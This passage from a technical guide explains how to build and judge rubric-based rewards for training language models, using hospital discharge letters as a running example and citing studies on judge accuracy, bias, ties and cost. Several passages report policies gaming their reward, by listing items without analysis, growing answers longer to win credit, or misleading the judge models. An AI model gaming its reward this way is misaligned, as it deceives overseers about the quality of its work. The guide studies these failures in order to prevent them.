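The choice matters more to a person reading the scores. Formula 1 gives an empty letter 0.375 because it contains no invented doses and no jargon, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it is more than a third of the way to a good letter. With formula 2, a letter that scores zero is no better than a blank page, and one with a negative score is worse.

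Some developers clip formula 2 so that no score falls below zero, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The last letter in the table would then tie with the empty one, and the penalty for its invented dose would have no effect. Clipping therefore weakens penalties for the poorest letters, which are most common early in training. Another mistake is to divide by the sum of signed weights. Gunjal and colleagues can divide by the sum of their weights because they give Pitfalls positive weights. With the hospital's signed weights, that sum would be only 4, and the first letter would score 2.

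### What a sum allows an answer to buy back

Under both formulas, the letter with an invented dose scores higher in the table than the accurate letter that lists only the medicines, because it earns 5 points for the warning signs and the appointment and loses 4 for the invented dose. If these were the only two letters in a group, training would push the policy towards the dangerous one.

One remedy is to increase the penalty. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the judge reset the weight of each absence criterion so that the penalty for breaking it at least equals the points the answer could gain from the presence criteria it protects. For a fault such as an unsafe instruction, the judge may set the weight at several times the highest one listed. In the hospital's rubric, a penalty of 6 would rank the letter with the invented dose below the medicines-only letter, and a penalty of 10 would tie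 it with the empty letter.

Developers can also make some criteria a condition for any reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The extra criteria affect the score only when the answer passes this test. If the hospital treated the medicines criterion this way, good advice could not make up for a missing medicine. But if every letter early in training missed a medicine, they would all score zero and the policy would learn nothing.

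*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a less severe method, which groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer passes all of them. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's absolute weights. Suppose the hospital groups the medicines criterion with the invented-dose penalty (9 points), groups warning signs with follow-up (5 points), and leaves jargon ungrouped (2 points). The letter with the invented dose now scores (5 + 2) / 16, or about 0.44, while the medicines-only letter still scores 0.6875. A letter with the medicines and the warning signs also scores 0.6875, because adding warning signs earns nothing unless the letter also includes the follow-up appointment.

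The researchers tested grouping by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. Training with an ordinary sum as the reward lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria not used in training. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered a third of this loss, and asking the judge for one score on the whole list recovered nearly 40%. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description with a clause naming a fault that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, well below the model's score before this training. A language model, rather than physicians, judged whether the answers met the criteria.

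They also found an easy way to detect the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the ordinary sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. With grouping, naming an item no longer helped (the reward fell by 0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8. The hospital could run the same test by deleting a medicine from good letters, or adding an unprescribed dose, and checking that the reward falls by enough.

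### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

A weight has its full effect only if the judge separates the letters that meet a criterion from those that fail it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the size of this separation the criterion's reward gain:

gain = average score when the criterion is met − average score when it is not

A criterion's effective weight in the expected reward is its assigned weight times its gain. Suppose the judge returns "met" for 95% of letters that list every medicine correctly, but also for 45% of those that don't. The gain is the difference between these rates, 0.5, so the assigned weight of 5 becomes an effective weight of 2.5. If the judge returns "met" for 95% of letters that include all the warning signs and 5% of those that don't, the gain is 0.9 and the assigned weight of 3 becomes 2.7. The warning signs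 then count slightly more than the medicines, although the nurse wanted the medicines to count more.

Fan and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.71 for yes/no verdicts from a judge built on Mistral-7B, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 between criteria. When they used the correct answers to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% with the judge's raw scores to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies that criterion's errors. Their own method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. If a criterion has a low gain, it is probably safer for the hospital to reword it or change the judge than to give it more weight, which would also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes.

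### One overall score

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Their best variant used implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall rating. The judge sees labels such as Essential and Optional instead of numerical weights, and the developers rescale its rating to between 0 and 1.

Besides its gain on HealthBench, the implicit version had a relative gain of up to 7% over direct rating on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The comparison with explicit aggregation is less conclusive than it looks, because it used only one set of hand-picked weights. The ambiguous wording of the Pitfall items may also have hurt the explicit version more, since a judge that rates the whole answer may work out what an item was meant to check.

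Their experiment with rubrics from different sources also included judges without a rubric, which helps separate the rubric's contribution from that of the reference answer it was based on.

| What the judge received, besides the question and the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric derived from a reference answer | 35.9% |

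A reference answer or a rubric alone improved the score by about 8 points, and a rubric derived from a reference answer improved it by 12. Much of the benefit thus comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, in either form. Rubrics also helped most with the weakest judge. In another test, giving a rubric to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but giving one to the 14-billion-parameter version raised it only from 24.9% to 25.0%.

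An overall rating needs one call to the judge instead of five, but it doesn't show the reason for a score. If a letter gets a 6, the nurse can't tell whether the judge missed the omission of a dose or took off points for an abbreviation. With a sum of yes/no verdicts, the nurse can check each decision. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to start with the sum, even though the overall rating may train a somewhat better policy.

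### Ties and saturated judges

Because GRPO's advantages are relative to the group, it cannot favour one of two answers with equal rewards, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer is tied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure ties in two ways in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have exactly the same reward, averaged over all groups. The share of uniform groups is the proportion of groups in which every answer has the same reward. In their example, six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%, but the group isn't uniform, so the policy can still learn from it.

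Some ties are correct, since two letters can be equally good, but others come from the weights. The hospital's five yes/no criteria allow 32 combinations of verdicts but only 15 different totals. A letter with only the medicines earns 5 points, and so does a letter with the warning signs and the appointment but an incomplete list of medicines. If the nurse thinks the first is better, raising the weight for the medicines to 6 would break the tie. Overall ratings have the same limitation, because the answers in a group of 16 can't all get different ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

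The verdict format also affects how well a judge ranks answers. Fan and colleagues compared raw scores, based on how much more probable "yes" was than "no", with plain yes/no verdicts from the same judge. The raw scores ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly, while the yes/no verdicts did so for 31.4%, partly because they often tied answers that truly differed. Using the judge's probability of "yes" gave 74.6%. Fan and colleagues warn that these probabilities tend to bunch near 0 and 1 and then behave like yes/no verdicts, but the loss in this test was small.

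A saturated judge gives nearly every answer the same verdicts, usually "met". Zhang and colleagues produced one by accident when they had a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, decide all the criteria in a single call, which made it return "met" much more often. For one policy training on science questions, the tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of uniform groups, which contribute nothing to training, rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

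The remaining groups can cause a different problem. Suppose a saturated judge gives seven letters a perfect score and mistakenly fails the eighth on one criterion. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the eighth letter has an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38 each, whether the eighth lost 0.01 or 0.8. One mistaken verdict then counts as much as a serious fault. A low tie rate doesn't prove that the judge is good, since random errors also break ties.

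### Three choices in asking for a verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the way developers prompt a judge affects the policy they train. Their standard method called the judge once per criterion and asked for a written critique followed by a yes/no verdict. They then changed one feature at a time by asking for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no, putting the verdict before the critique, removing the critique, or covering all the criteria in one call.

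They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO, using groups of eight answers and formula 2. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Medicine and science had two test sets each, so the two policies and two judges gave 16 comparisons of trained policies for each change. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the tests. To measure the judges' accuracy in eight settings, they compared the judges' verdicts on saved answers with the combined judgment of three stronger models.

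| Change | Trained policy better than with the standard method | Tie rate | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | Lower in 8 of 8 settings | Mixed with the small judge, lower in all 4 settings with GPT-OSS-20B |
| Verdict, then critique | 12 of 16, with 2 equal | Higher in 6 of 8 | Best of the three critique options in 5 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 |

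The comparison of ratings with yes/no verdicts is the clearest case in which more accurate judging failed to produce a better policy. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes/no verdicts in every setting, yet they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ratings capturing finer differences between answers. With the small judge, ratings led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

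The accuracy figures for the two formats are hard to compare because the study scores them differently. A yes/no verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses accuracy in proportion to its distance from the stronger models' average. A 7 loses 0.3 if the average is 10, although both might have become "yes" in the other format. This stricter scoring may explain part of the drop in accuracy. It also makes ratings look steadier on repeated calls, since a change from 8 to 7 counts as a small disagreement. In seven of eight settings, the judge's critique also supported its yes/no verdict more often than its rating.

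Asking for the verdict first helped most with the small judge, where it gave the best or joint-best policy in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so asking for the verdict alone should work about as well. It did in only some of the tests, perhaps because of the prompt's wording or chance.

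These results also show that the tie rate is a poor predictor of training success. Asking for the verdict first often produced more ties and still trained better policies. In the most extreme case, when GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without writing critiques, 38.8% of groups were uniform, compared with 6.2% under the standard method. Yet the trained policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench, against 0.261 with the standard method. Uniform groups waste computation, but the other groups can evidently be enough to train the policy well.

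Judging all the criteria together took fewer calls but generally made the verdicts worse. The small judge returned "met" more often at every position in the list, especially near the start and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B was much less affected. The hospital has only five criteria, so it can judge each one in a separate call and avoid this risk.

Most of the differences between trained policies were small, often under 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, and many were within the variation between repeated runs. The final grader also belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and may share its preferences. The researchers repeated the experiment with a policy and a judge of 7 billion parameters each. Ratings won three of four comparisons, verdict-first won three of four against critique-first, and judging the criteria together won two. These comparisons use the highest score from each training run, which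 tends to overstate every method's performance.

A judge can also be useful without any training. When Zhang and colleagues used overall scores from 0 to 100 to choose the best of several answers, the chosen answer beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The gain averaged 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with forty.

### Rubric scores and pairwise comparison

A developer could drop absolute scores and ask the judge which of two letters is better. The strongest evidence for this comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested both methods with 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) to 30 tasks from a legal benchmark with expert-written rubrics. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and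 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers combined the lawyers' judgments on each task and checked whether the combined judgments matched the intended order. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for comparisons. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

The gap is much smaller for individual judgments, and combining them widens it. The better answer won 66.9% of direct comparisons and had the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer 67% of the time, a majority of 17 lawyers will pick it more than 90% of the time. Adding more rubric scores only makes their average more precise, and what the rubric measures may not match the intended quality. Answers from two different levels received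 the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria.

Length accounts for much of the lawyers' success with comparisons. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer than the better one, the better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Under a simple model in which length helps either answer equally, the win rate without a length advantage would be about 57%. This is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the researchers didn't adjust the rubric scores in the same way. A longer legal answer may also contain more useful analysis.

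All eight language-model judges that the researchers tried also recovered the intended order more often with comparisons, including GPT-5.4 (59.9% against 42.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (89.0% against 46.5%). Penalties were a large part of the problem for GPT-5.4, which gave better answers more positive points but also deducted more from them for faults. Without the deductions, it ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. *RubriX* (2026) also reports poor results for automated rubric judges on this benchmark, with average rank correlations of at most 0.068.

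*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, objects that no one had validated these rubrics against graded answers. It also objects that the prompts raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Yang and colleagues partly address the second objection by testing answers that were strong in some respects and weak in others. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers took part in that test.

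*JudgmentBench* doesn't test which method trains a better policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Its task resembles GRPO's, since both require ranking several answers to the same prompt. But during training, a judge usually evaluates each answer only once, so the figures for individual judgments are more relevant than the correlation of 0.908. A policy trained on comparisons could also learn to write longer letters if the judge shares the lawyers' apparent preference for length. Viswanathan and colleagues' results favour rubrics, because their checklists produced better policies than preference-based reward models did, but their instructions were easier to turn into a list than legal analysis is.

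Comparisons would also take more computation than rubric verdicts in large groups. Eight letters make 28 pairs, fewer than the 40 verdicts the hospital's rubric requires, but sixteen letters make 120 pairs and need only 80 verdicts. The judge also has to read two letters for every comparison. The two methods can be combined by giving the judge the rubric when it compares letters. *SoK* cites a test on US exams in which this combination matched ordinary rubric grading, which suggests that the hospital would gain little by giving up verdicts the nurse can check.

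## Choosing the judge model

During training, the judge for the discharge letters will return hundreds of thousands of verdicts, and nobody will read most of them, so developers have to choose it on evidence they gather beforehand. They can compare candidates on five points: accuracy on each criterion, the balance between false credit and missed credit (a verdict of "not met" on a criterion that the letter meets), repeatability, cost per training run, and how closely the judge is related to the policy. They should test candidates on letters written by the policy itself, because a judge with a good benchmark score may still overlook the mistakes this policy makes.

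### Accuracy and the direction of errors

Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison for a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The untrained model answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each candidate judge graded the answers against the rubrics. They treated the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as correct. False credit and missed credit are shares of all verdicts, so each judge's three figures for a subject add up to about 100%.

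| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, medical | False credit, science | Missed credit, medical | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
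| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

In both subjects, every judge gave false credit more often than it missed credit, but the ratio varied a lot. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B had almost the same agreement on medical answers, but GPT-5-mini gave false credit more than five times as often as it missed credit, while GPT-OSS-20B made the two errors about equally often.

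The panel is only a stand-in for people. On other answers that medical and science experts had labelled, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. Measured against experts, GPT-4o-mini was still worse, but by a smaller margin than in the table, and GPT-OSS-120B was about as good as the frontier models.

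A judge's average accuracy also doesn't show how well it handles difficult verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. *OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern for judges of agents that operate computers. On the full test set, one judge cost 1/42 as much as another and was only about 3 points less accurate. On the hard cases, the best judge costing under $3 for the full set reached 57.0%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $100.

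Two judges can err about equally often but in opposite directions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods, with five models each, on 931 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a phone. People had labelled each attempt a success or a failure. One method using a Qwen model was right 80.1% of the time, and another using Claude was right 79.0%. The reported precision and recall imply that the first judge passed about 176 failed attempts and rejected about 9 successful ones, while the second passed about 32 failed attempts and rejected about 163 successful ones.

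The effect of each error depends on how many letters are already good. Suppose 80 of 100 letters list the medicines correctly. Judge X passes all 80 but also passes 10 of the 20 faulty letters. Judge Y rejects all 20 faulty letters but also rejects 10 of the good ones. Both are right 90% of the time. Yet X's reward gain, the difference between its average scores for good and faulty letters, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while Y's is 0.875 − 0 = 0.875. If only 20 letters were good and each judge still made 10 errors of the same kind, X's gain would be 0.875 and Y's 0.5. False credit also does harm at any stage because it rewards the policy for the fault.

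A judge should also return the same verdict when given the same letter again. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, doesn't guarantee this. When Wang, Gu and colleagues ran each model three times at this setting on 100 attempts, the standard deviation of each model's scores ranged from 0 to 4 points.

### Whether accurate judges train better policies

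Wang, Gu and colleagues also used some of these judges to train a phone agent with 7 billion parameters using GRPO, changing only the source of the reward between runs. The reward came from either a program that inspects the phone's state or one of three models given the same judge prompt. The same program then measured how often each trained agent succeeded. The table gives the best result from each run.

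| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained with more accurate judges performed better. GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model were equally accurate, but 93.7% of the attempts that GPT-5.2 passed were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which fits the idea that rewarding failures harms training more than missing successes does. The evidence for this is weak because the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set at the end of training, and each reward source had only one training run. The lead of the agent trained with the program is partly built in, because the program supplied both the reward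 and the test.

A judge's accuracy is a less reliable guide when the candidates are close, as the earlier comparison of ratings and yes/no verdicts showed. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a range of judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Agreement with frontier models helped identify very weak judges but did not predict how the others ranked by training results. The hospital can therefore use accuracy to rule candidates out, but needs a short training run to choose between the best ones.

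### Judges that reason before scoring

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes longer but often improves the answer. In their March 2026 study, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason this way provide better rewards. They had GPT-OSS-120B, the "gold" judge, rate answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its ratings. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give only the rating. The researchers trained the main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on the gold judge's written reasoning and then with GRPO. Each judge supplied the reward for training policies built on three different models, and the gold judge scored those policies on 1,000 new prompts.

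With non-reasoning judges, the gold scores rose and then fell, as described earlier, and a larger judge only delayed the decline. The gold scores kept rising with reasoning judges, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Some policies got high scores by misleading the judges, including the gold judge, so a high gold score in this study doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

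The difference between the judges was hard to see before training. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge that also received rubrics from the gold judge agreed with the gold judge at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did so at 0.893. Yet only the policies trained with the non-reasoning judge showed the usual decline in gold scores.

The reasoning judges' results depended on their access to the gold judge's reasoning and on how much they reasoned. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without that access, led to the same decline as non-reasoning judges.

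| Reasoning effort of the 8-billion-parameter judge | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 0.799 |
| Medium | 200 | 0.860 |
| High | 982 | 0.893 |

The policies received higher scores from the gold judge as the effort increased. But this takes a lot of compute. The researchers used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

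Reasoning first may not help every small judge the hospital could use. An untuned Qwen3 model in reasoning mode improved the policies very little, and Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge often trained better policies when it gave the verdict before the critique. Small judges may need training on a stronger judge's reasoning before their own becomes useful. The judges in this study gave overall ratings, and a yes/no decision about one dose may need much less reasoning.

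### Known biases and how to counter them

Features unrelated to the criterion also bias judges. The best known are the order of the answers, their length, their formatting and the model that wrote them.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can affect which one it chooses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges by showing them each pair in both orders and measuring how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the related Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Strong models can also show this bias on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

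The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, in both orders, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a test of methods for reducing bias, found that this helped on ordinary pairs but lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on a benchmark of deliberately deceptive pairs. One answer in each of those pairs was clearly better, so declaring a tie discarded a correct verdict. The hospital avoids the problem in training because its judge reads one letter at a time.

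Length bias is harder to avoid. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when people rated two answers as equally good but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did.

Training can amplify a judge's preference for long answers. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on medical questions with several judges. Before training, only 4% of the policy's answers reached 4,000 characters. After training, 16% did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini and 97% with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the most accurate judges in the first table, so accuracy on individual criteria gives little protection against this problem. The rubrics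 probably cause part of the growth in length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each presence criterion.

In this experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815. The score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts was 0.314 with the penalty and 0.296 without it. The hospital could have a program subtract points from any letter over the limit, so that the judge's length bias doesn't matter above it.

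Formatting was the largest bias in the test of bias-reducing methods, with a severity of 0.40 to 0.76 for four judges. Asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias but did not remove it. For a Claude model, severity fell from 0.68 to 0.49. It would be simpler for the hospital to strip headings, bold type and bullet points from every letter before the judge reads it. If the nurse cares about layout, a program or a separate criterion can check it.

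Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on objective criteria that a program could check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

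Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. Seven of the eight judges also showed the bias without a rubric, so rewriting the criteria is unlikely to remove it.

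In GRPO, a uniform bonus for the policy's own style would cancel out, because every letter in the group comes from the policy. The bias Pombal and colleagues found is more harmful because it gives false credit to letters that fail a criterion, which narrows the gap between good and bad letters. If the hospital's policy is a Qwen model, its judge should preferably come from another family.

### Judging the policy with a copy of itself

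Using a copy of the policy as the judge has produced good results, even though no judge could be more similar to the policy. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Unlike the policy, the judge was given a ten-item rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper. This gave the judge an advantage, because checking a plan against the rubric is easier than writing the plan without it.

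The judge also had seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail and keeping cost and effort low. For each rubric item, it listed the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke, and the item counted as met only if the list was empty. The researchers had noticed that models small enough to run locally were often too lenient, so they told the judge to list the plan's weaknesses before it looked at individual items. This made it stricter and brought it closer to larger models. A plan over 750 words lost a full point, as much as it could earn from the entire rubric.

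Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model's. But the trained model won only 36.4% of the comparisons on feasibility, which penalised unnecessary complexity.

The self-judge's scores did not reveal this problem, but an outside judge's did. During training, the self-judge's scores for cost and effort improved, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, which played no part in the reward, got worse. After about step 120, the self-judge's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer tracked them, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

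Plesner and colleagues got worse results from self-judging. A policy built on Qwen3 8B and judged by the same model ended below its untrained baseline on HealthBench. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.76 when measured against frontier models on hard prompts. Gemma 4 26B had the same score, but the policy trained with it as judge was one of the best. The researchers did not identify the cause. Goel and colleagues used a larger model, a strict length limit, and an outside judge to decide when to stop training, any of which might explain the different outcome.

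Self-judging offers the hospital few advantages. It makes sense for a laboratory training the strongest model available, because no better judge exists. The hospital's policy will probably be small, and stronger judges from other model families are cheap.

### Panels of judges

Several judges can correct each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine models on a classification test of about 1,000 items. If ϕ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth

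effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ϕ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if they had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

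*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that taking the median score of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge in any of seven comparisons. Pombal and colleagues report that panels of judges reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that a second judge is better used to identify answers with unreliable scores. They first trained a policy with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The policies' HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. They then combined pairs of judges in different ways.

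| Judges supplying the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

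The method treated an answer as disputed if the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. It replaced a disputed answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in the group, which made its advantage zero, so the answer had no effect on the update. With Gemini and DeepSeek, about 5% of the answers were disputed. Confidence weighting gave less influence to a judge whose probabilities were spread over several ratings.

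The gain may be smaller than it looks. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.330 with the 30% threshold, 0.314 with no threshold, and 0.273 with a 35% threshold, which excluded about 2% of answers. These differences suggest a good deal of chance variation between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, although a grader from another model family also ranked the combined method first.

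Ignoring disputed answers is risky for the hospital. If one judge spots an invented dose and the other misses it, the letter has no effect on training, even though the policy should learn to avoid such letters. A safer rule for this criterion is to apply the penalty if either judge finds an invented dose, and to accept some false alarms.

### Selecting a judge for the discharge letters

The hospital's developers could proceed as follows. The numbers of letters and the limits are invented.

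1. They list four or five models from families other than the policy's. At least two should be models that the hospital can run on its own computers, because discharge notes contain patient data.
2. They have the untrained policy write 200 letters, and people label each letter on all five criteria. Invented doses may be too rare in these letters to test the judges, so the developers add one to 50 further letters.
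3. They run each candidate with the judge prompt and count false and missed credits for every criterion separately. They reject any judge that overlooks more than 2 of the 50 planted doses, however good its average.
4. They run the remaining judges again on the same letters and count the verdicts that change. They also pad some letters with harmless sentences and add bold type to others, neither of which should change a verdict.
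5. They estimate the cost of a full training run with each judge.
6. They train the policy briefly with the two best judges and have a reference judge and the nurse compare the resulting letters.

The cost estimate starts from the number of calls per step. Plesner and colleagues used 120 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. With the hospital's five criteria and one call for each, the same set-up needs

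120 notes × 8 letters × 5 criteria = 4,800 calls per step

A run of 100 steps then needs 480,000 calls. If each call takes 2,000 tokens for the note, letter, instructions and verdict, the total is 960 million tokens. The prices below are the judging costs that Plesner and colleagues measured on HealthBench, divided by the number of tokens used.

| Judge | Price per million tokens | Estimated cost of the run |
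|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.25 | $6,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.83 | $5,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.14 | $134 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.08 | $78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.013 | $12 |

These figures are rough because prices change, providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and letters may get longer during training. Groups of 16 letters, which Mahmoud and colleagues used, would double the cost. Comparing letters in pairs would raise it much further. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

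Cheap judges can be good enough. Plesner and colleagues found that policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored only about 0.01 below those trained with the best judge for each test, averaged over their medical, legal and financial tests. They picked this model after seeing the results, so a hospital choosing in advance might do slightly worse. Gemma can also run locally. On one H100 graphics processor, it would take about 14 hours to grade 96,000 HealthBench answers, as many as the hospital's training run would produce.

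An even smaller judge might work if the developers have enough labels to train it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the judge's written verdict with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Training a policy with a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge raised its rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

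The hospital can then spend its money on the reference judge, which checks far fewer letters. Checking 200 letters at each of ten points during training takes 10,000 calls, or 20 million tokens. At the prices above, this would cost about $125 with Claude Opus 4.6.

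## Measuring the judge against human labels

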